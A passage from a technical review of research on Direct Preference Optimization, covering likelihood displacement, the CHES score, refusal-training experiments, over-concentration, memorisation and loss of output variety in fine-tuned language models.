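According to Razin and colleagues, Pal and colleagues had earlier proposed edit distance as a simpler measure of similarity. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one response into the other. Pal and colleagues showed in controlled settings that training on pairs with a small edit distance can make the preferred response less likely.

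The coefficients in Theorem 3 help explain why. Suppose two responses differ in one word and then continue with the same token. The policy gives this token a probability of 0.9 after the preferred word and 0.8 after the rejected one, and only one other token is possible. At this position, α⁺ is 0.02 and α⁻ is 0.04. The gradient from the preferred response pushes the token's probability up, while a stronger gradient from the rejected response pushes it down. If the two hidden embeddings have the same length, the changes to the unembeddings lower the token's probability after the preferred word whenever the embeddings' cosine similarity is above 0.5. Contexts that differ by one word may well be that similar. A large enough change in the hidden embedding itself could still offset the fall.

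If the probabilities are reversed, to 0.8 after the preferred word and 0.9 after the rejected one, α⁺ is 0.08 and the same changes raise the token's probability. Even with a small edit distance, the token's probability therefore falls only if the policy predicts the shared continuation better after the preferred word, which is likely if SFT has already trained it on the preferred responses.

The preferred response can also lose probability when the edit distance is large, because two responses with few words in common, such as two polite refusals, may still have similar hidden embeddings. On ordinary preference data, Razin and colleagues found that CHES predicted which pairs lowered the probability of the preferred response, whereas edit distance did not. Edit distance only partly indicates how similar the hidden embeddings are.

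CHES does not predict which responses will gain probability. Theorem 7 gives a formula for any response, but it contains coefficients whose signs are hard to know in advance. The theory can therefore identify a pair likely to cause displacement, but not whether the probability will go to a good paraphrase or an answer with the opposite meaning.

Treating hidden embeddings as free parameters is also a considerable simplification. In a real network, changing the embedding of one text changes those of many others, so training on one prompt can affect the answers to another through the layers that the theory leaves out. The theory does include some interference between prompts, through the shared unembeddings. Adding a preference pair can lower the probability of another pair's preferred response if the added pair rejects that same response, and sometimes even if its responses are quite different.

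### Whether the lowering half is useful

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised in 2026) offer some evidence against weakening the lowering half of the DPO gradient as much as possible, which the results above might suggest doing. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, they studied which half of the gradient leads the model to the answers it eventually gives.

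Researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on UltraFeedback and recorded the final model's answers to prompts it had not trained on. For earlier checkpoints, they then calculated whether each half of the gradient alone would make those answers more likely. They used the inner product of two gradients, which predicted the effect of a real training step almost perfectly.

For new prompts of the same kind as the training data, the raising half produced most of the model's movement towards its final answers, and the lowering half had no clear effect in that direction. For prompts from HH-RLHF, a different data set, the raising half at first moved the model towards its final answers while the lowering half moved it away. Later in training, the lowering half moved the model towards those answers and the raising half opposed that movement. Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller and newer model,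 showed a similar late shift.

Wang and colleagues suggest that lowering the probability of rejected responses may help DPO generalise beyond its training prompts. But the final answers are just the ones the model gives when training ends, and they may not be good. If displacement had moved probability to worse answers, the lowering half would still count, under the same method, as moving the model towards them.

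Early in training, the half of the gradient that lowers the rejected response's probability opposed the final answers, yet removing it then reduced the model's win rate. Late in training, removing the half that raises the chosen response's probability also reduced the win rate. These two tests indicate that each half can be useful even while it works against the direction of training. Neither test removed the lowering half late in training, when it supposedly helps with unfamiliar prompts.

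A modified version of DPO gives more direct evidence about that period. Wang and colleagues began training with only the raising half and gradually shifted the weight until only the lowering half remained. This schedule had higher win rates than standard DPO on AlpacaEval for Pythia, Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, averaged over three runs each. Late lowering steps can therefore occur alongside better answers, at least after the raising half has made the preferred responses more likely. But the schedule changes the weight on both halves at once, so the gain could also come from the strong raising phase at the start.

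## Experiments that tracked where the probability went

The CHES score can identify pairs that are likely to make their preferred response less probable, but it does not predict which responses will become more probable. To find out, researchers need either a problem small enough to list every possible response or samples from the trained policy. Many studies have neither and log only the probabilities of the responses in the preference pairs, which can show that those responses lost probability but not which others gained it.

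*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports the average log-probabilities that GPT-2 Medium, a model from 2019, gave to the responses in 100 pairs from HH-RLHF. Between epoch 1 and epoch 1,000, the average fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for preferred responses and from −258.9 to −436.9 for rejected ones. But a log-probability of −247 is a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷, so these responses had almost no probability to lose, and the paper's log doesn't include the many other responses whose probabilities changed at the same time.

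*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probability of both responses also fell on held-out test pairs, which the model had not trained on. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on the phenomenon, so there is little doubt that it occurs.

### Problems small enough to list every response

Rafailov and colleagues trained a recurrent network on three demonstrations, then on a single preference pair made from two of them. Each response consisted of three choices among three actions, giving 27 possible sequences, few enough to compute the probability of every one throughout training. They ran DPO, IPO and SLiC at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

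Probability moved from the pair to a few of the other 25 sequences, and the trends were similar at every β, but the DPO runs were noisy. One run at β = 0.1 seemed to leave a substantial share of the probability on the preferred sequence, so Rafailov and colleagues repeated it three times and again got noisy curves. They attribute the noise to the loss, which many different policies minimise equally well.

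One of the other 25 sequences was the third demonstration, which the network had learned to produce during fine-tuning. Probability that moved there would be less worrying than probability that moved to a sequence that was not in its training data.

In the task with eight prompts and eight responses, the probability that rose from 0.11 to 0.23 was that of a single unseen response, which Xu and colleagues picked out as an example. They do not say whether any preferred response lost probability. The gain could have come entirely from rejected responses, so the experiment shows only that an unseen response can gain probability, which is a weaker result than displacement.

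### One prompt and one-token answers

Razin and colleagues ran a similarly complete test on real language models. They used single-token answers, so the model's next-token probabilities covered every possible answer.

The experiments used 1,000 prompts from Persona, a data set that asks a model whether it would say a given statement. OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, all from 2024, were first trained for one epoch of SFT on one-word answers. Each model was then trained for 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with a single pair, such as "Yes" preferred to "No", at β = 0.1. Each pair of words was tested in ten runs with different prompts. The results include only the runs in which the loss fell at every step, which left between five and ten for each pair.

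The vocabulary has separate tokens for "Yes" and "yes", each with and without a leading space, shown as ␣ in the table. Gains are measured from the start of DPO.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall of the preferred token | Largest average gain after 5 steps | Largest average gains after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Yes +0.87 | ␣Yes +0.60, Yes +0.18 |
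| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes +0.40 | ␣No +0.44, ␣no +0.40 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Yes +0.88 | Yes +0.71, ␣Yes +0.19 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | No +0.82 | No +0.84, no +0.02 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Yes +0.53 | ␣yes +0.69, yes +0.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Sure +0.79 | Sure +0.86, sure +0.01 |

The largest fall in probability, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because almost all of that probability went to other spellings of "yes", which a user would have read as the same answer. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign, and call it "catastrophic" only when the response that gains probability means something substantially different.

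The clearest catastrophic case is OLMo-1B trained to prefer "No" to "Never". After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the three biggest gainers in all eight runs. In the Llama runs with "Sure" preferred to "Yes", the words "Perhaps", "Maybe", "Never" and "No" each made a sizeable gain in one of the five runs.

These gains did not last. After 25 steps, no token with an opposite meaning was among the top three gainers in any DPO run, and in the OLMo runs "␣no" had gained 0.90. IPO, run at a tenth of the learning rate, showed the same pattern more slowly. In its OLMo runs, "Yes" had gained 0.50 after 25 steps but dropped out of the top three by step 100.

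Each fall in the third column is the largest drop between any earlier and any later step, so it usually starts from a peak that training itself had produced. "Sure" dropped from 0.98 to 0.39 at some point in the Llama runs, yet it ended 0.86 above where it began. In a version without SFT, "Sure" fell from 0.99 to almost 0 while "␣certain" rose by 0.93. By step 100, "Sure" had recovered to 0.99 above its starting value, so the same run would count as severe displacement or as a complete success depending on the checkpoint.

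It's unclear which checkpoint matters most in practice. Ordinary training shows the model each pair once or a few times, which is closer to 5 steps than to 100. But updates on thousands of other pairs change the same weights between repeats.

### Which pairs lower the preferred response

Razin and colleagues used full-length responses to test whether the CHES score identifies the pairs responsible. They ranked 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs by score and took five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They then trained a fresh copy of each model on each subset for one epoch, or 16 updates at a batch size of 32.

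Without exception, the higher a subset's percentile, the more probability its preferred responses lost. In the low-scoring subsets, the preferred responses became more likely. The results were similar with IPO and on AlpacaFarm, a second preference data set.

Razin and colleagues repeated the test with subsets ranked by edit distance and by the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings. Neither measure predicted the outcome. In nearly all of these subsets the preferred responses gained probability, and the few losses were minor. So a particular group of pairs seems to cause much of the displacement, and running DPO on ordinary data does not automatically produce it, at least in short runs at a low learning rate.

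Response length affects the CHES score because nearly all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive (over 99% of those examined in Llama-3-8B). The comparison did not include length as a separate predictor, so token counts alone might have predicted some of what the score predicted. The experiment also logs only preferred responses, so it can show which pairs lower their probability but not which responses gain it.

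### Following the most likely tokens

To find where the probability went, Ren tracked additional responses, including one he constructed. At each position in a preferred response, he took the model's most probable token given the preceding part of that response. He calls the resulting sequence of tokens the argmax sequence. Its probability rose steadily during DPO, while the probabilities of preferred, rejected and unseen responses all fell. The probability of a second argmax sequence, built from a random response, rose in the same way.

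The model would not necessarily write either sequence, because each token is the most likely one after the preceding words of an existing response, not after the most likely tokens at earlier positions. The result may not be grammatical. Its rise in probability shows that the model became more certain of its first choice at each position, as expected from the squeezing effect.

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) quantified the same pattern. They trained Pythia-410M, a small model from 2023, on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and measured average changes in log-probability under DPO and IPO.

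| Responses | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −11.90 | −0.95 |
| Unrelated to the pair | −27.55 | −7.82 |

Under DPO, the log-probability of the rejected responses fell by 26.35, and that of the argmax responses rose by 5.85. Unrelated responses lost slightly more than the rejected ones, which DPO was supposed to suppress. Most unseen responses lose probability and a small number that were already likely gain it, so the common description of probability flowing to "unseen responses" is inaccurate. A gain of 5.85 is modest for a whole response. Over 100 tokens, it would make the top choice at each position about 6% more probable on average.

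A response outside the preference pair can gain probability even when training moves the pair as intended. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a run in which preferred responses became more likely and rejected ones less likely, but another output that had been highly probable after SFT also became more likely. Logging only the pair's probabilities would not have revealed this.

### Refusal training

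Samples from the trained policy come closest to what a user would see. Song and colleagues used such samples to measure reverse KL, but that measurement doesn't show what the samples contained. Finding that out requires reading them or sorting them into categories.

Responses are convenient to categorize by whether they refuse a request, and Razin and colleagues did this in their most realistic experiment. They tried to increase refusals in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to refuse many harmful requests. They trained on 85% of 435 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for refusals, and held out the rest.

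Each model wrote two responses to each prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose between them. Both were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

After one epoch of DPO, the share of refusals on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on the held-out prompts. The preferred responses also lost log-probability. In some examples, the model had written two refusals to a request before training but complied with it afterward.

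This is the best evidence that displacement can make training do the opposite of what was intended. It shows what kind of response gained probability in models that people actually used, trained on preference pairs made in the standard way. Training had no competing goal, such as keeping the model helpful, that could explain the change. However, the learning rate was high. It was the largest of five values at which training remained stable, and 50 times the rate in the CHES test. A lower rate on the same pairs might have done less damage.

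The same experiment compared two remedies. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, averaged over tokens so that length would not determine the selection. The second kept all the pairs and added an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred response. Both prevented the fall in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as 5%, but beyond that the refusal rate dropped again.

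Filtering also shortened training. Keeping 5% of the roughly 370 training pairs leaves about 18. With the single epoch and batch size of 32 that Razin and colleagues report, that is one update, compared with 12 for the full set. Training on a random 5% of the pairs as a control would have separated the effect of the choice of pairs from that of shorter training. The rise in refusals counts in favour of filtering, because stopping early would not obviously produce it.

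Two further runs suggest that the kind of pair matters. Most high-scoring pairs had either two refusals or two non-refusals. Training on either group alone lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset. This is hardly surprising for pairs of non-refusals, since DPO then raises the probability of a compliant answer. The drop after training on pairs of refusals is surprising, and displacement is the natural explanation.

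The other run paired human-labelled refusals with human-labelled non-refusals, taken from many models. The preferred responses became more likely, and the refusal rate did not fall. This run also used a learning rate one fifth as high, so again either the clean pairs or the lower learning rate could explain the result.

*Suan* (2026) describes safety training with a different outcome. In Gemma 2 models, DPO sharply lowered the probability of preferred responses, just as in the SORRY-Bench runs. But across the models tested, DPO's harmlessness scores were among the best, though the models also refused harmless requests more often. Apparently, refusals in general became more probable even though the specific refusals in the training data became less so. So we can't tell from a fall in the probability of preferred responses whether a model has become more or less safe. The strength of training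 also matters. At β = 0.01, a Llama 3.1 model trained with DPO got worse in both safety and quality.

### Safety and coding data that the model did not write

The SORRY-Bench pairs came from the models themselves, but Xu and colleagues studied the more awkward case in which the pairs come from elsewhere. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on Alpaca, a general instruction data set, and then ran DPO on SafeRLHF, whose responses have separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Two scoring models released with SafeRLHF rated the outputs. The helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, the model that the SafeRLHF developers published.

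| Training | Helpfulness | Safe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO after SFT on Alpaca | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after further SFT on safe SafeRLHF responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | +2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, first round | −3.22 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | −2.96 | 99.9% |
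| PPO | +1.69 | 99.5% |

Xu and colleagues attribute plain DPO's poor result to distribution shift, meaning that the preference pairs contain text unlike what the model would write. This explanation is consistent with the squeezing effect, which is worst when rejected responses are already improbable. Further SFT on safe responses from the same data set made the model more likely to write such text, and the share of safe outputs rose by 16.4 points.

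But this SFT also teaches safe behaviour directly. The paper lists a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 52.1% safe outputs before DPO, but doesn't say what data it was fine-tuned on. If that is the model with the further SFT, about 10 of the 16.4 points were already present before DPO.

As on SORRY-Bench, removing pairs with two responses of the same type made the model safer. Here there is also a simpler reason, which is that if both responses are unsafe, DPO raises the probability of an unsafe response even when it works perfectly. Removing the pairs with two safe responses also made the model much less helpful, because those pairs carried most of the information about what makes a safe answer useful.

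In iterative DPO, the model from the previous round becomes the new reference, and a learned reward model labels newly generated responses. This raised the share of safe outputs to PPO's level, though the outputs were much less helpful. The improvement is consistent with distribution shift having caused the earlier failure, but the reward model or the several additional rounds of training could also have helped.

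None of these runs tracked probabilities. The scores measure the average quality of the sampled outputs, so we can only infer that bad unseen responses gained probability in the first DPO run.

The inference is easier to draw from the same paper's coding experiment, which used the largest model in any of these studies, the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama from 2023. The model was tested on CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. Each preference pair consisted of a correct program from the data set and an incorrect one. The model wrote 1,000 programs for each test problem, and up to 10 that passed the public tests were then run on hidden tests.

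| Training | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

Xu and colleagues found that after one epoch of DPO, the model solved no problems and wrote many meaningless fragments of code. These fragments resemble neither the correct programs in the preference pairs nor the incorrect ones, which were real attempts at the problem. So probability had evidently moved to bad responses outside the pairs. Xu and colleagues do not report how many outputs were meaningless, or what happened to the probabilities of the programs in the pairs.

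Ren gives two examples of broken output from dialogue models after DPO. In one, the model thanks the user over and over. In the other, advice on calf exercises turns into question after question beginning "What if it makes you". He attributes such loops to probability concentrating on likely tokens, which he measures with the argmax sequence, but two examples don't establish how common the loops were.

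DPO can also change the margin a lot while leaving the model's outputs as they were. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three failed attempts to use DPO to teach refusals to a family of one-billion-parameter models for Brazilian Portuguese. In the second attempt, which used pairs generated by the model itself, the training metrics were nearly perfect, and only sampling revealed that the model still complied with harmful requests. It refused none of the 16 held-out requests it was given. This is a small sample, and a model that refused 15% of such requests would still refuse none of 16 in about 7% of tests.

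## Whether too much probability on preferred responses does harm

A clean test of whether over-concentration does harm would raise the probability of preferred responses, change nothing else, and check whether the model's outputs got worse. Few experiments approximate this, partly because DPO often makes preferred responses less likely. Most of the evidence is correlations between the probability of preferred responses and the quality of outputs, and these usually have more than one explanation.

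### Likelihood and quality in two Cohere models

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC, with six settings per method. Each run lasted one epoch, on either 62,600 UltraFeedback pairs or a larger proprietary set. During training they tracked the average log-probability per token of held-out preferred responses. They then used a closed-source reward model to compare the outputs on 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models.

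Win probability was highest when the preferred responses were moderately likely. For both model sizes, a quadratic curve fitted the results with about 25% less error than a straight line. An extra parameter always improves the fit somewhat, but this one removed more than 40% of the variance that the line left unexplained. A wide gap between the likelihoods of preferred and rejected responses also did not guarantee quality. In the DPO and IPO runs, very large gaps often coincided with falling win probability after 1,000 steps, about half an epoch.

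In the DPO and IPO runs, preferred responses lost probability as training went on, so the checkpoints on the high-likelihood side of this hump probably include many that had barely changed from the starting model. These could score poorly because they had learned little, rather than because of over-concentration. On the low-likelihood side, preferred responses had become too unlikely, which is displacement.

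The closest thing to an intervention was a set of DPO runs with an added SFT term. The win probability hardly changed when the term had little effect on the probability of preferred responses, and the outputs did not reliably improve even when the term raised that probability. So making preferred responses more likely is not a good target in itself, but these runs do not show that it does harm.

Models with higher preferred likelihood also tended to recall facts better on two sets of trivia-style questions. The score measures how many words an answer shares with a short reference answer, so long answers score lower. Asked where Dakar is, one model answered "Senegal" and scored 100%. Another, with a lower preferred likelihood, gave the same country in a two-sentence answer and scored 8.7%. GPT-4o judged only whether answers were correct and found a similar trend, so length doesn't fully explain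 the result. Shi and colleagues describe the high-likelihood models as better at memorising facts. It is also possible that these models changed less during training and so forgot less.

Models that assigned lower likelihood to preferred responses used a wider range of word sequences across prompts. Early in training, variety and win probability rose together, but variety kept rising after win probability began to fall. This measure of variety counts distinct word sequences, so it does not distinguish useful variety from nonsense.

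### Two warning signs

Shi and colleagues propose two measurements to tell when the likelihood of preferred responses has fallen too far. Both use the ten most probable tokens at each step of generation. The first is the entropy of those ten tokens, which is high when their probabilities are similar and low when one or two dominate. The second is their total probability, or top-ten mass.

To see how the two measurements behave, suppose one position has a preferred token and one serious competitor, with any remaining probability spread thinly over thousands of other tokens. Entropy is in bits, calculated after rescaling the probabilities of the top ten tokens to add up to one.

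| State of the policy | Preferred token | Competitor | Outside the top ten | Entropy | Top-ten mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Some displacement | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Severe displacement | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Spread into the tail | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Over-concentration | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

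As the preferred token loses probability, entropy rises until a competing token becomes more likely, then falls. Entropy followed this pattern in the DPO and IPO runs on UltraFeedback, and it often changed direction at about the same time as win probability. When entropy and preferred likelihood fall together, this suggests that probability has gathered on a few other tokens, which is consistent with the squeezing effect.

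When the top-ten mass shrinks, probability has moved to the many tokens that the model would otherwise almost never choose. Outputs become more random, and the model may switch language mid-text. Shi and colleagues saw the top-ten mass shrink with the hinge loss on UltraFeedback, where entropy kept rising while quality fell. It did not shrink in their runs on the proprietary data, so a developer who watched only this measure would have missed the declines there.

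The last row of the table matters most for over-concentration, because entropy also falls when the preferred token takes nearly all the probability. To tell this apart from severe displacement, one also has to know whether the preferred responses became more or less likely. In the DPO and IPO runs that deteriorated, they became less likely. The evidence for entropy as a warning sign is that two curves turned together, which could also happen if both depended on how far training had gone.

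### Win rates at different distances from the reference

The best-known curves for over-optimisation in DPO, IPO and SLiC come from the summarisation runs by Rafailov and colleagues, in which win rate rises and then falls. In the runs with a small β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked after only about 180 updates, a quarter of the epoch. The learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 updates, so these models peaked only about 30 updates after it reached its full value.

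Each win rate came from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A dip between two checkpoints could therefore be noise, but the same hump recurs across losses and model sizes. Rafailov and colleagues fitted it with a formula from earlier work on RLHF,

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where R stands for quality, d is the square root of the reverse KL, and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. It halved the error of a quadratic in the KL itself, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The data support a hump more firmly than they support this particular equation.

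Among IPO models of the same size, how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs was unrelated to win rate. The two were correlated across sizes only because larger models both ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries.

The policies may have over-learned length, since people often prefer longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training loss. Win rates still rose and then fell, and the correction may have made the decline worse, so length cannot be the only cause.

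They also tested how well a response's length predicted its log-ratio, using responses that each policy had written to new prompts. Length was a better predictor for smaller models and for runs that stayed close to the reference. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move, relies on simple features such as length. Some of the correlation is arithmetic, because a policy's own outputs have positive log-ratios on average and longer outputs add up more terms. That effect should grow with distance from the reference, so it might help explain the result for the smallest models, which moved furthest, but not the result for runs that stayed close.

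The harm depends on what changed in the policy as well as on how far it moved from the reference. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compared several methods on HH-RLHF, each at four values of β. The best result from its own variant, which adjusts the KL penalty during training, beat DPO's best. The variant also got better results at a given KL than the moving-reference method by Gorbatovski and colleagues.

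Over-concentration on preferred responses probably did not cause the harm in the summarisation runs. Rafailov and colleagues found that the average log-ratio of held-out preferred responses was negative, so those responses had become less likely. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) also points to displacement, which it attributes to poor regularisation on text that the current policy did not generate.

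### Why preferred responses often should become less likely

A fall in the probability of preferred responses looks like a failure, but *From r to Q* (2024) argues that it should happen under DPO's usual recipe. The argument is about averages. Let p be the distribution that the preferred responses come from. Adding and subtracting log p gives

average log-ratio of preferred responses = KL(p‖π_ref) − KL(p‖π)

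The first term measures how badly the reference fits the preferred responses, and the second measures how badly the policy fits them. If SFT has already fitted the reference to those responses, the first term is close to zero. The average log-ratio is then approximately the negative forward KL, −KL(π_ref‖π), which starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes.

In the three-response example from the derivation of DPO, the policy's average reward nearly doubles at the optimum, from 0.070 to 0.135, while the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the reference falls to −0.33. If both responses in each pair are sampled from the reference and labeled using the Bradley–Terry model, the average log-ratio over the preferred responses is still −0.30.

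The formula also predicts that, without SFT, the log-ratios of preferred responses should have room to rise, because the reference fits those responses poorly. *From r to Q* reports that when DPO started from a model without SFT, the implicit rewards of preferred responses stayed above zero and the average implicit reward had little discernible trend.

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether the fall in likelihood did harm by plotting win rates against the square root of this estimated forward KL. Performance improved at first as held-out preferred responses became less likely, then declined once their likelihood had fallen past a certain point. They conclude that falling likelihoods are "even necessary for improvement" under the standard procedure. This is true only to the extent that the reference model already fits the preferred responses. If it fits them poorly, the policy can improve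 while making them more likely.

The forward-KL argument doesn't establish how large a fall can be before it becomes unhealthy. It also doesn't apply directly to the training responses, which are a tiny sample of what p could produce. Even if the reference fits p perfectly, it gives each long response an extremely low probability, so the policy could still memorise the training responses and raise their log-ratios enormously.

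In practice, pairs in a data set interfere with one another. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that one gradient step on a single pair made the preferred response and a response with a similar meaning more likely, while unrelated responses hardly changed. A step on a whole data set lowered the probability of many preferred responses. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning, which let an update for one response affect others. Over-concentration on whole responses is therefore more of a concern when a model trains repeatedly on a few pairs than when it makes one pass over a large data set.

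### Preferred responses that start out unlikely

Responses that the reference model would almost never write have the most room to gain probability. This can be tested on models that describe images, because developers often have a stronger model correct the errors in a model's own description and use the corrected version as the preferred response. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4V to correct responses from two LLaVA-1.5 models. They measured the average log-probability per token of 200 heavily revised responses.

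DPO barely changed these averages, but they rose clearly when SFT on the revised responses and the data's reference answers came before DPO. The order of training also greatly affected hallucinations, which are descriptions of things that are not in the image. The table shows the share of responses that contained a hallucination on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images.

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
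|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| DPO without the SFT stage | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| SFT only | 23.2% | 21.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.6% | 12.8% |

Yang and colleagues give two explanations for the weak effect of DPO alone. The more convincing one is that an unlikely response can gain a large log-ratio, which shrinks the pair's weight in the gradient, while the response remains far too unlikely for the model to produce. The other is that the reverse KL penalty would be enormous for a policy that often wrote something the reference almost never writes, but the DPO loss contains no such penalty.

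Per-token measurements can also hide a large change in the probability of a whole response. A rise of 0.05 in log-probability per token would be hard to see in a plot, but over 200 tokens it adds 10 to the response's log-ratio. Even so, a response that began with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ would rise only to about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁶.

After SFT, DPO roughly halved the hallucination rate while changing the policy very little. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average per-token KL between the policies before and after DPO, measured on the revised responses, was 0.025, compared with 0.276 for SFT. The DPO loss included extra terms, so this was not plain DPO. Still, the large increases in the probability of the preferred responses came mainly from SFT, and they were accompanied by fewer hallucinations.

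One of the extra terms discouraged the probability of preferred responses from falling below its starting value. Without it, the share of outputs that endlessly repeated sentences or phrases rose from 0.6% to 6.7% for the smaller model and from 0.8% to 4.6% for the larger. Yang and colleagues conclude that the falling probability of preferred responses hurt their models, whereas in the summarisation results a moderate fall was associated with improvement. Both findings can hold if the harm depends on how far the probability falls and which outputs become more likely instead.

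### Memorised responses

Memorisation is the most direct sign that a policy has put too much probability on particular training responses. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested IPO for memorisation in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*. They gave a model the code around a missing piece and had it fill the gap using the most probable token at each step. They counted an example as memorised if the output differed from the missing code by at most about a tenth of its length, and a control model that had not trained on the example did not produce it.

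The main test, whose results are in the second column of the table, used 3,562 synthetic Python programs, each with a random line as the target. The third column has the results for programs whose targets were invented file paths that looked like personal information.

| Training | Lines of code | File paths |
|---|---|---|
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
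| RLHF, with the examples in the reward model's data | 0.9% | 0% |

Training with IPO led to about as much memorisation of the lines of code as ordinary fine-tuning, and about twenty times as much as RLHF. In RLHF, the policy receives only a score from the reward model, and a score carries little information about the exact text. IPO's finite target margin evidently did not prevent some training responses from becoming the policy's most likely outputs.

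The comparison is imperfect because the RLHF and fine-tuning runs used a different model, Gemini Nano-1, and the control for IPO was the original Gemma without any of this training. Some matches might therefore come from learning the general style of the programs rather than memorising them. IPO reproduced almost none of the file paths, while ordinary fine-tuning reproduced half, so heavy memorisation is not inevitable.

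Even so, this is better evidence of harm from over-concentration than the win-rate curves. A model that repeats private code does harm even if a judge likes its answers, and a win rate would not reveal that harm. Pappu and colleagues did not test DPO, and we cannot infer from their IPO figures how much it would memorise. Without IPO's target margin, DPO could memorise more, but displacement often lowers the probability of its preferred responses, which would work against memorisation.

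### Loss of variety

Over-concentration should also make a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) generated 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

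| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, trained on long reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, trained on broader data | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO removed almost six times as much variety from the other version as from the Think model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this mostly to the preceding SFT, which had left the Think model with little variety to lose. But the two versions were also trained on different preference pairs, and neither had a run without DPO for comparison. On a few mathematics and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased variety.

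Some of the lost variety was among incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss over all of post-training remained on an instruction-following test, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and less than 10% on HumanEval, a coding test. In creative writing, answers became 63% less varied, yet a judge model preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Post-training therefore helps someone who wants one good story but makes the models less useful for generating 16 different ones.

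The base model's variety is not necessarily the right standard. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be more or less varied than the text they should match, and that fine-tuning can correct both problems. A drop in variety also does not show that probability went to preferred responses, because the squeezing effect would make answers more alike too.

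DPO can narrow a model's outputs even when it fits the preference data perfectly. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) argues that the objective behind RLHF and DPO greatly over-represents majority preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The optimal log-ratio margin between A and B is log(0.6/0.4)/β, which is 4.05 at β = 0.1 and gives A 98.3% of the probability. At β = 1, A would get 60%.

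Both figures fit the comparisons correctly, since 60% agreement shows which answer more people like but not how often a model should give it. Always choosing A is right if the aim is to please the largest number of people with a single answer, but 98.3% is far too much if the model should reflect the range of opinion, and more labels or a better optimiser would not change that.

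## Changes to the loss and the data that limit the problem

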